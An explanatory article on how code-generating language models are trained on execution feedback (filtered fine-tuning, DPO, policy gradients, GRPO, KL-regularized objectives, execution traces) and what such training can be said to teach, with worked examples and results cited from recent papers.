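# Do code-generating language models learn from execution results, and what do they learn?

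## What does it mean to say that a model learns from execution rather than from text?

A code-generating language model is a neural network that writes programs one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of existing text, most of it source code. Many of them then run the programs it writes and use the results to train it again. A result can be a pass or fail on a set of tests, a running time or an error message. If the program defines a neural network, the result can also be that network's accuracy after some training.

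In 2026 some researchers wrote that models trained in this way absorb regularities about which programs work, and that these come from the measurements rather than from anything written down. This claim is hard to judge because the models had already processed an enormous amount of text about what works, and because "learn" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

### Training on text

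Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were source code in 87 programming languages, 10% were English text related to code, and 3% were Chinese text unrelated to code. They also cut some of the files into three pieces and trained the models to supply the middle one, which still means predicting existing text.

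This objective does not measure whether a program works. A file with a subtle bug counts as much as a correct one, and the model becomes more likely to produce either. However, the text does contain some information about execution. Guo and colleagues used a compiler, a quality model and hand-written rules to remove code with syntax errors and other defects from their data. Their English text came from GitHub documentation and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where programmers report what crashed, what ran slowly and what fixed it. A model can thus learn that a certain kind of layer speeds up the training of a network because somebody measured the effect and wrote about it.

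A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. For DeepSeek-Coder, these were instructions with suitable answers, totaling 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining. The version with 6.7 billion parameters solved 49.4% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a common benchmark, before fine-tuning and 78.6% after. Fine-tuning still trained the model to imitate its examples and used no scores from running programs, so a steep rise in the share of working programs does not prove that a model has learned from execution.

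Both stages are forms of textual supervision, which means training a model to predict the next token of given text. The text can come from any source, and it can even be a program that the model itself wrote a moment earlier.

### What running the program adds

HumanEval uses execution in an older way, to grade a model without changing it. The benchmark was introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and contains 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small check that a function returns the right value for a given input. People wrote the problems by hand because the models under study had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

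Execution results become a source of learning once they are used in training. Here, execution feedback means any information obtained by running a program. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the step from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning as one from "learning from examples" to "learning from outcomes". Reinforcement learning methods make a model's outputs more or less probable according to a reward.

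The distinction between learning from execution and learning from text is useful but a little too simple, because the result of a test run can reach a model as text to process, as a reason to keep or drop a training example, or as a numerical score. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) turned compiler errors and failing tests into exercises in repairing C++ programs. The model received the error as text, and executable checks scored its repairs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team used execution at three stages. The team first generated records of multi-step coding sessions, discarded those in which the task had failed, and trained the model to predict the remaining records. In the fine-tuning that followed, a separate program tried out proposed code and commands so that the team could drop answers that did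 not work. Reinforcement learning came after that, with unit tests supplying the reward.

The purest case of learning from execution uses a scalar reward, which reduces the feedback to a single number with no explanation. But not every reward in this field comes from execution. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and sorted rewards into three groups: those that come from compiling and running a program, those for resembling a reference solution, and those assigned by a second, learned model. Only rewards in the first group depend on what the program does, because a program with one wrong sign can resemble the reference almost perfectly and still fail every test.

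Even that kind of reward covers only what somebody chose to run. As Masud and colleagues note, a program may compile and fail its tests, or meet its functional requirements and still have a security flaw. The tests can also come from a questionable source. For part of its reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team had models write the unit tests and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. A pass then means that the program behaves as most model-written solutions do. That is usually a good sign of correctness, but it depends less on facts outside the models than, say, a measured running time does.

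### Two networks and two numbers

Neural network design is a convenient example because a network is a short program whose accuracy is easy to measure. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equally large classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

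Suppose a user asks a model for a small network that sorts these images, and the model writes two candidates. The user trains each for one epoch, or one pass through the whole training set, and then tests them on new images. One network gets 28% right and the other 51%. Guessing would give 10%. Both figures are low compared with those of finished networks. Krizhevsky lists an early convolutional network, the standard type for images, with a test error of 18%, or 82% accuracy. Accuracy after one epoch is a proxy score, a measurement used in place of the result the user wants. It is attractive because it takes minutes, while full training can take hours.

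The two programs receive scalar rewards of 0.28 and 0.51. The better program may have more layers, a different learning rate, an extra normalization step and twenty different variable names. The rewards don't show which of these made the difference, and a second run from another random starting point would change both numbers somewhat. Training can only pick out what good programs have in common over many such comparisons. A model could learn the lesson at once from a sentence such as "put a normalization layer after each convolution", provided somebody had already discovered it.

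Before anyone runs anything, the model already favors some programs over others. For a request *x* it gives a program *y*, consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model's prior is the set of these probabilities before it sees any result for the task at hand. Suppose that 60 of a thousand answers to the request follow the weaker design and 20 follow the stronger one, perhaps because the weaker design is common in the tutorials in the pretraining data. The average accuracy of these 80 networks is 33.75%. If training on measured results reverses these two counts, the average rises to 45.25%, although neither design has changed and the model has produced no new one. An empirical prior is a prior that measured results have shifted in this way, toward programs that do well when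 run.

The comparison is always with the base model, meaning the model before the training on execution feedback under discussion. The base model may already have gone through instruction fine-tuning, and perhaps earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. Whatever it learned from that earlier training belongs to its prior.

Two more image datasets help to check whether such a preference is specific to CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same format and total number of images but divides them into 100 classes of 600 each, such as beavers and tractors. Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers) in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The dataset contains over 600,000 single digits cropped from Google Street View images and is also available at 32 by 32 pixels.

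### Three readings of "internalize"

The discussion started with a claim by Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) in *From Memorization to Creativity*. They repeatedly fine-tuned a code model on the more successful of the neural networks it had designed. In the abstract of the first version, from January 2026, they wrote that large language models can internalize "empirical, non-textual rewards". In a later version, they changed the wording to "progressively internalizing empirical architectural priors".

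"Non-textual" describes an accuracy well, but it describes the model's training data less accurately. In this procedure, the accuracies were used only to choose which programs the model imitated, and programs are text. "Internalize" is even vaguer and can mean three things.

The weakest reading of the claim that a model learns from execution is only that its outputs have shifted toward high-scoring programs. To support this, an experimenter samples programs from the base model and the trained model with the same prompt and sampling settings, runs all of them, and compares the two distributions of scores. Comparing only the best program from each model would be misleading, because drawing more samples tends to produce a better one. The comparison must also include programs that fail, or a model that rarely writes a working program could look better than it is. To show that the scores caused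 the shift, and not just the additional training, the experimenter also needs a third model trained on the same number of programs chosen without regard to their scores.

An output shift of this kind is a real change and can be very useful in practice, but it requires very little of the model. A model that had memorized the 51% network from the example and returned it for every request would pass the test.

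A stronger reading is that the model has learned a regularity that also holds on tasks, datasets or training lengths it was never scored on. The natural test is to train the model on one-epoch scores from CIFAR-10, freeze its weights, and then have it generate networks for SVHN, or train its CIFAR-10 networks for a hundred epochs instead of one. If these networks still beat the base model's, the model has learned something more general than how to score well on one measurement. The weights must be frozen because repeating the whole training on SVHN, with SVHN scores, would only produce a second output shift. That would show that the method works on more than one dataset, but not that anything the model learned from CIFAR-10 carried over to SVHN. The longer training tests whether the model has learned only which designs do well in their first epoch, since a design that learns quickly at first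 may stop improving early.

Such transfer is not automatic. The Qwen Team trained models on records of successful coding sessions, each made within one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. More of this data steadily improved bug fixing within the same scaffold, but the gains carried over to other scaffolds only to a limited extent. Even when transfer seems to occur, its cause can be hard to identify. On AIME25, a set of competition math problems, the finished Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 83.07 and the general model Qwen3-Next scored 69.64. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that skill in reasoning about code transfers to mathematics. That may well be right, but the coding model had also trained on trillions more tokens, some from web pages about mathematics, so the difference cannot be attributed to execution feedback alone.

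On the strongest reading, the model has learned something about outcomes that it can use for tasks other than generating code, such as predicting a result. To test this, an experimenter would give the model the two networks from the example, preferably written by somebody else, and ask which will be more accurate after one epoch. Over many such pairs, random guessing would be right half the time. It would be more informative to compare the model with the base model, which may know the answer from its pretraining text, and with a crude rule such as "choose the network with more layers". Finding that the model assigns a higher probability to the better program would not be enough, since the same preference produces the output shift.

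*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a test of this type for ordinary programs. The model is given a program and its input and must predict what the program will print. The reward is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for decimal numbers. This experiment doesn't settle the question for a model that designs networks, for two reasons. First, a reader can work out a program's output step by step from its code and input, but nobody can work out a network's accuracy by reading its definition. Second, the model was rewarded for predicting, so success shows that a model can learn to predict when it has practiced predicting. Under the strongest reading of "learns from execution", a model that has only ever received scores for the programs it wrote would have to become better at predicting the scores of other programs.

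## How does a measured result change the model's weights?

For any program *y* and request *x*, calculus gives the direction to move the weights to make the program more probable. This direction is the gradient of the log-probability, written ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*). Training on text moves the weights a small step in this direction.

A small change in the language model's weights changes how often the model writes a given program, but not that program's score. An accuracy of 0.51, for example, comes from a separate process, such as a few minutes of network training, so it has no gradient with respect to the language model's weights. Training methods therefore use the score to decide which programs should become more or less probable, and by how much, and they compute the gradient from the text of the programs.

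### Scores that stay in the prompt

The simplest way to use a score doesn't change the weights. A search program shows the model some earlier programs with their results, prompts it for a better one, runs the new program, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. The model can then take the place of random mutation in an evolutionary algorithm. *NNGPT* (Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, EvoPrompting, in this way.

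Such a search can find very good programs, but once the user clears the prompt, the model's prior is the same as before. The prompt also has limited room. Kochnev and colleagues gave a model one reference network and varied the number of additional networks, which were chosen for high performance. The networks it generated had an average accuracy, balanced across datasets, of 51.5% with one additional network, 53.1% with three and 43.0% with five. With six, the model produced only seven usable networks.

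Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats learning from the prompt and learning in the weights as two approximations to the same Bayesian update. The difference still matters when asking what a model has learned, because only a change in the weights remains without the prompt. Khalid and colleagues kept the prompt constant throughout their fine-tuning cycles, so the changes they measured come from the weights.

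### Filtered fine-tuning

The easiest method to describe is filtered fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, break it into three steps. The trainer samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them and keeps the best, and then fine-tunes the model to maximize

*L*(θ) = Σ log *p*θ(*y* | *x*), summed over the kept answers,

where θ stands for the weights. The trainer can stop there or sample again from the updated model.

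The reward does not appear in this formula, so the measurements affect fine-tuning only through the filter. With a threshold of 40% accuracy, as in the loop of Khalid and colleagues, a network that reached 41% counts as much as one that reached 60%. A common variant multiplies each log-probability by the reward, which gives more weight to examples with higher rewards. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives this weighted form and places several well-known self-training methods in the same family.

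The kept set also reflects what the model could already do. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, a range of integers and a series of filtering and arithmetic steps described in words, and asked for the resulting number. The model wrote out its reasoning rather than a program, but the scoring was as strict as a unit test. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 prompts, then removed wrong answers and duplicates, which left 7,961. Only 595 of these, or 7%, came from the 34 hard prompts, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts, so fine-tuning on this set mostly trains the model on what it already does well.

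### Pairs ordered by score

A trainer can also compare two programs for the same request and use only the fact that one scored higher. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a better program *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β log [*p*θ(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [*p*θ(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

Here *p*₀ is the base model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method reacts to a given change. Each fraction measures how much more probable a program has become since training began. A step raises the log-probability of *y*⁺ and lowers that of *y*⁻, and the steps shrink as the gap between them widens. The size of the difference in scores doesn't affect the step, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.28 has the same effect as a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50, even though another run could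 easily reverse the order of the second pair.

Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*, used pairs more simply. They automatically generated 6,000 functions that crop, recolor or otherwise transform training images, and measured each one by training the same network on CIFAR-10 for one epoch. They matched functions with better ones and wrote the "B better than A" pairs as instruction examples. They then trained the model to predict this text, using an objective with no term to lower the probability of the worse function.

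Over 28 rounds, the mean accuracy achieved with the model's functions rose from 43% to 56%, although each round contained only ten functions and the means fluctuated considerably. The best accuracy per round barely changed. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that the model had begun to resize images to 256 pixels, among other sizes, and concluded that it had associated this size with high accuracy. But they had added 1,180 examples with that size to the training data, so imitation would also explain the change.

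### The policy gradient

Filtering and pairing are both ways of turning scores into examples. A policy gradient starts from the quantity the trainer wants to increase, which is the average reward of the model's programs:

*J*(θ) = Σ *p*θ(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*), summed over all possible programs.

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

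∇*J*(θ) = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇*p*θ(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*θ(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*) ∇ log *p*θ(*y* | *x*) = E[ *r*(*y*) ∇ log *p*θ(*y* | *x*) ].

The last expression is an average over programs that the model writes, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling some programs, running them, and multiplying each one's text gradient by its reward. The trainer doesn't have to differentiate through the compiler, the tests or the training of a neural network.

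*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this gradient with the one for ordinary fine-tuning. When the reward is 0 or 1, the policy-gradient step points in the same direction as the step from filtered fine-tuning, which trains only on the programs that pass. Suppose the model writes *N* programs, of which *K* pass. The failures contribute zero, so the policy-gradient estimate is the sum of ∇ log *p*θ(*y* | *x*) over the passing programs, divided by *N*. Filtered fine-tuning divides the same sum by *K*. At a pass rate of 2%, its step is therefore 50 times longer, which the trainer can offset with a smaller learning rate.

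This holds for one on-policy step, meaning a step on samples from the current model. The step changes the weights, so the old passing samples no longer represent what the model writes. A policy-gradient method draws new samples or corrects for the difference, while filtered fine-tuning usually keeps training on the old samples, often for several epochs.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that carrying on still makes some sense, because it raises a lower bound on the average reward. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out, is short. If *p*₀ is the model that produced the samples, then

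*J*(θ) = E₀[ *r* · *p*θ/*p*₀ ] ≥ E₀[ *r* · (1 + log(*p*θ/*p*₀)) ] = E₀[ *r* log *p*θ ] + a constant,

where E₀ is the average over programs from *p*₀. The middle step uses the fact that any positive number *u* is at least 1 + log *u*. What remains on the right is the objective of filtered fine-tuning. The two sides are equal when *p*θ = *p*₀ and usually drift apart as training proceeds, so a long run on one old batch can keep improving the bound while the true pass rate stands still.

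The identity also shows how a single number can affect a program of hundreds of tokens. The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the reward multiplies all of them equally. A variable name in a passing program therefore gets the same push as the normalization layer that made the program pass. Over many samples, the pushes on irrelevant tokens tend to cancel because those tokens appear in both passing and failing programs. With few samples they don't cancel completely, and the model also learns incidental features of the programs that passed.

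### GRPO

Most of the practical difficulty of policy gradients lies in this noise. One remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Any constant will do without changing the average update, because probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log *p*θ(*y* | *x*) over the model's own programs zero. GRPO takes its baseline from a group of programs sampled for the same prompt, and replaces each reward *r*ᵢ by an advantage:

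*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

For pass/fail rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) expresses the advantage in terms of the pass rate *q*. A pass has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and a failure has −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)), so the rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If one program in a group of eight passes, it gets about 2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If seven pass, each gets 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

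Unlike subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update. It multiplies each prompt's contribution by 1/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 7 for one that it solves 2% of the time. GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more weight than filtered fine-tuning on a single pool of all the passes does.

When scores are continuous, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the absolute size of the differences between them. In a group of two networks, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their accuracies are 0.51 and 0.28 or 0.51 and 0.50. In larger groups the advantages reflect the relative distances between scores, but a group of nearly equal networks still produces an update of normal size, driven largely by measurement noise. Kochnev and colleagues apply a GRPO-style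 update to neural network design, with a reward that combines valid syntax, a successful run and accuracy after a short training on CIFAR-10. This combined reward at least separates programs that crash from those that train.

If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Chaudhry found that, in training on prompts of mixed difficulty, rewards were equal in 26–29% of groups in the first 25 steps and 61–70% in the last 25, because the model more often solved a prompt on every attempt.

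GRPO's advantage over filtered fine-tuning varies between experiments. With prompts that the base model solved only some of the time, Chaudhry measured 77.8% accuracy on new problems after GRPO and 66.9% after filtered fine-tuning, against 67.3% for the base model. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap. Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller difference in mathematics. Their 7-billion-parameter model started from an average of 23.6% on three benchmarks and reached 52.3% with filtered fine-tuning, 56.1% with a version that corrects for stale samples, and 56.3% with GRPO. A DPO version that repeatedly collected new pairs reached 48.8%.

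The two results are compatible. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems available, while Chaudhry's single-round version reused one batch of answers to at most 100 prompts. Much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from fresh samples. Chaudhry's experiment cannot fully separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from failed answers, because GRPO differed from filtered fine-tuning in both respects.

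The content of the reward mattered, though. When Chaudhry replaced the reward with a coin flip in a single GRPO run, accuracy fell to 47.7%, well below the base model's.

### What the best possible update looks like

Maximizing the average reward alone leaves a lot open. If several programs pass, a model that always writes the same one scores as well as a model that writes all of them. Many trainers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

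maximize E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over programs from the new model, and β sets the price of each unit of it. Fan and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, both derive the solution. If the model could take on any probabilities at all, then at the optimum no small transfer of probability from one program to another would help. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) to be the same for every program, and solving for *p* gives

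*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence.

Under the formula, training multiplies the ratio of two designs' probabilities by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reward is accuracy, and the base model writes a design with 28% accuracy three times as often as one with 51%. Training reverses that ratio, a ninefold change, when β is about 0.105. If the reward is instead 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training raises a 2% pass rate to 53% at a β of 0.25 and to 99.8% at a β of 0.1.

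As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to passing programs, which keep the relative proportions they had in the base model. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. A single round of filtered fine-tuning would also produce it if the model perfectly imitated an unlimited supply of passing programs. For finite β, Fan shows that fine-tuning on sampled programs weighted by exp(*r*/β) aims at the same *p*\*. The methods therefore share a target in theory, but actual training may produce a different distribution. For example, Chaudhry set the penalty to zero, which leaves nothing in the objective to favor one set of passing programs over another.

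The base probability is a factor in the formula, so if *p*₀(*y*) is zero, *p*\*(*y*) is zero too, whatever the reward. In practice, the model never writes such a program, so nobody measures it. Mroueh's proof that GRPO raises the success rate also assumes that the rate starts above zero.

A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, but a program with a probability of one in a trillion is unlikely to appear in a million samples. Sampling settings can also reduce a program's probability to exactly zero. Khalid and colleagues limited each choice of token to the 50 most likely, then to the most likely of those that together held 90% of the probability.

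The formula leaves out one way a real model can get around this limit. The same weights determine the probability of every program, so a step that makes one program more probable also changes the probability of related programs that the model has not sampled. Experiments are needed to show whether this effect is large enough to be useful.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes two kinds of network. Plain networks send data through one layer after another, and residual networks add shortcuts around some of the layers. Plain networks make up 90% of the outputs, and 1% of the plain networks pass an accuracy threshold. Residual networks make up the other 10%, and 20% of those pass. Suppose also that fine-tuning can change how often the model writes each kind, but not which networks it writes within a kind.

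Out of 1,000 programs, 9 plain and 20 residual networks pass. Residual networks make up 20/29, or 69%, of the passes, so a model that imitates the passing programs perfectly will write residual networks 69% of the time. Repeating the sampling, filtering and imitation gives the following results.

| Rounds of imitation | Residual networks among outputs | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.9% |
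| 1 | 69% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 98% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | just under 20% |

Each round multiplies the odds of a residual network by 20, the ratio of the two pass rates. After *n* rounds, the share of each kind is proportional to its original share times its pass rate raised to the power *n*, so adding rounds has the same kind of effect as lowering β. The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method, an older optimization technique that repeatedly fits a distribution to its best samples.

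The pass rate rises almost sevenfold, even though the model writes only networks that it could already have written before. Reweighting alone can never raise the pass rate above 20%. On the learning curve, the early rounds look like rapid learning and the later ones like a plateau.

The highest pass rate the model can reach depends on how finely it can distinguish its own programs. If the 20% pass rate arises because a quarter of the residual networks have a normalization layer and pass 80% of the time, while the others always fail, a model that learns to include the layer can reach 80%. If it could single out individual programs that always pass, it could reach 100%, as in Dymetman's filtered model. But if networks with the layer pass only when training happens to start from a good point, the model can't get past 80%.

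### How much information a result carries

The example assumes unlimited samples. In practice every result costs a run, and a pass or fail carries little information. If a fraction *q* of programs passes, one result carries on average at most

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits.

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 0.14 bits of information when 2% of networks pass, 0.96 bits when 38% pass, a maximum of 1 bit when 50% pass, and 0.19 bits when 97% pass. The 2%, 38% and 97% rates are close to the shares of trained networks that cleared Khalid and colleagues' threshold in their first, tenth and eighteenth cycles. A fixed threshold is therefore least informative at the beginning, when almost every network fails, and near the end, when almost every network passes.

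A low pass rate at the beginning of training hinders GRPO more, because it needs both a pass and a failure in the same group. At a pass rate of 2%, all eight programs in a group fail about 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and the group then has no effect on the weights. At a pass rate of 38%, all eight fail only about 2% of the time. An even chance of at least one pass at the 2% rate requires sampling 35 programs.

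A whole training run also supplies little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit per answer. By that count, training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million answers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supply 5.3 million bits. The post tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning, the smallest possible version of LoRA performed as well as training all the weights, even though it trained only about 3 million weights for a model of 8 billion. This result is consistent with the low count but does not prove it.

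By comparison, a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning still changes models so quickly. It suggests that the few bits in a reward are all about success at the task, while nearly all the information in text is about other things. On this account, a few bits are enough only if the base model is already close to doing the task and succeeds some of the time.

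A finer score can carry more than one bit. If repeated runs can reliably distinguish 32 levels of accuracy, one measurement carries up to 5 bits. However, more bits do not guarantee a better model. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a pass/fail reward with one based on the share of unit tests passed. The finer reward sped up early learning, but ultimately improved pass@1 only slightly and did worse than the pass/fail reward on pass@k for larger *k*.

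The same arithmetic helps settle whether filtered fine-tuning learns from text or from execution. Its objective is textual, since the model learns to predict the next token of given programs. But the model wrote those programs itself, and at a pass rate of 2%, the filtered model is only 50 times as likely to write each passing program as it was before. This raises the program's log-probability by log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, regardless of the program's length.

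If the trainer skipped the filter and fine-tuned the model on everything it had written, the first step would be zero on average, for the same reason that a constant baseline has no effect. This holds only if the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Khalid and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.20, which strongly favors likely tokens, so imitation would have shifted their model somewhat even without a filter. Apart from such effects, the trainer uses the sampled text to update the weights, but the new information comes from which samples the filter keeps.

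## Do scores teach something that traces, error messages and explanations do not?

Running a program can produce more than a score. The interpreter, the software that executes the program, may print an error message, and a tracing tool can record each step. A person or another model can also write a critique.

Suppose a model has to write a function that averages the positive numbers in a list, but it writes *x* < 0 where it needed *x* > 0. With the list [3, 5], the function counts no numbers, divides by zero and crashes. The model can learn of this in four forms:

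| Form | What the model receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | Everything except that the program failed |
| Error message | Division by zero in the last line, for the input [3, 5] | Why the count was zero |
| Critique | The comparison is the wrong way round | Whether the critic is right |
| Trace | All variables at every step, with the count staying at 0 | Which values should have been different |

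Longer forms of feedback don't always explain more. The error message points to the last line, where the program stopped, but the mistake is further up. A model could respond by making the function return 0 whenever the count is zero, which prevents the crash but leaves the function wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that a model receives accurate output from a tool and still misjudges the cause. The trace is the most complete record, but it helps only a reader who knows that 3 and 5 should have been counted. The critique states the cause directly, but unlike the other forms, it can be false.

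Some failures leave little to describe. If the function had returned a wrong number instead of crashing, it would have produced no error message, although a test could still report the expected and actual outputs. For a neural network with 28% accuracy, a trace would contain an enormous number of arithmetic steps, and no single step would be the mistake.

Text can carry far more information than a pass or fail result, which is a single bit. However, the score, the error message and the trace all follow from the code and its input, so a reader who could execute the program mentally would learn nothing new from them. A language model can learn from them because it can't execute programs mentally with reliable accuracy, which suggests training it to do so.

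### Training on traces

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, used traces as training text for the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. The team pretrained the model on 8 trillion tokens, then trained it on 5 trillion more, 30% of which were data collected mainly by running software. This data included traces of over 120 million Python functions. Each step of a trace lists the local variables, with an ellipsis for any value that has not changed, and then the line about to run. The team also used 3 million records of an AI agent trying to fix bugs in code repositories, including the computer's responses to its commands.

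This training still uses text as supervision, but the interpreter produced much of that text. The team traced both correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems and kept the agent's failures as well as its successes. The model therefore learned what a given program does when it runs, but, as in ordinary pretraining, it did not learn to prefer programs that work.

To measure what each kind of data contributed, the Meta team pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training it on 1 trillion tokens of different data mixtures. The first two result columns below are from CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a short Python function's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. The last column shows the share of real repository bugs in SWE-bench Verified that the model fixed after some fine-tuning but no reinforcement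 learning.

| Data added to the mixture | Output prediction | Input prediction | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests (proposed code changes) | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces improved output prediction by 29 points but did not improve bug fixing. Training on the agent records, which resemble bug fixing much more closely, improved bug fixing by 3.7 points. In this experiment, then, the model mostly learned the skill shown in the kind of record it was trained on.

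The full-size model also went through reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and repository tasks. Before this stage, it predicted outputs better by writing a trace (87.3%) than by reasoning in ordinary language (83.3%). Afterwards, it reached 87.7% with a trace and 94.3% with ordinary reasoning. The model apparently learned from the scores to reason more effectively, which it had not learned from the traces. The comparison is approximate because the sampling settings also changed. Reasoning also took more than twice as many tokens as a trace, 1,164 against 497 on average.

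In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) examined where the model's simulated execution goes wrong. Strings made up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani then chained simple operations together. The model correctly executed all 70 chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data. For strings, Rahmani used only functions that the model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, the model would get about 79% of chains of five right, but it got only 25% right. Rahmani's explanation is that the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbors, so the model may fail to find a separator that is in the string.

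On programs that repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down the wrong next command. When given the correct command at each step, it still tracked the values with 90% accuracy after 128 steps.

### Adding scores to traces

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues combined traces with scores. They had a language model rewrite traces as explanations in ordinary language and discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output. They used the remaining 80 million or so for fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for predicting outputs correctly.

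Before reinforcement learning, training on the explanations raised accuracy on CruxEval from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Maimon and colleagues then rewarded models with and without this training for predicting the outputs of contest programs. On one set of these programs, the larger model reached 77.3% with the explanations and 71.8% without them, while the smaller model reached 59.4% with them and 45.9% without. The explanations therefore still helped after the models were trained with scores, especially the smaller model.

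Scores also added a lot to a model that had already been trained on traces. The released Code World Model correctly predicted the output of 57.7% of its own contest solutions. A version that Maimon and colleagues rewarded for both solving problems and predicting outputs was correct on 80.2%.

They then tested whether better prediction helps a model write programs. The model wrote a solution, predicted its output on the example tests, and revised the solution if the prediction looked wrong. It solved 63.2% of problems from the CodeContests collection, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems in one attempt. With real test results instead of predictions, the figure was 65.3%. Predicted results gave roughly half the benefit of real ones, though both revising systems used more computation than the single attempt.

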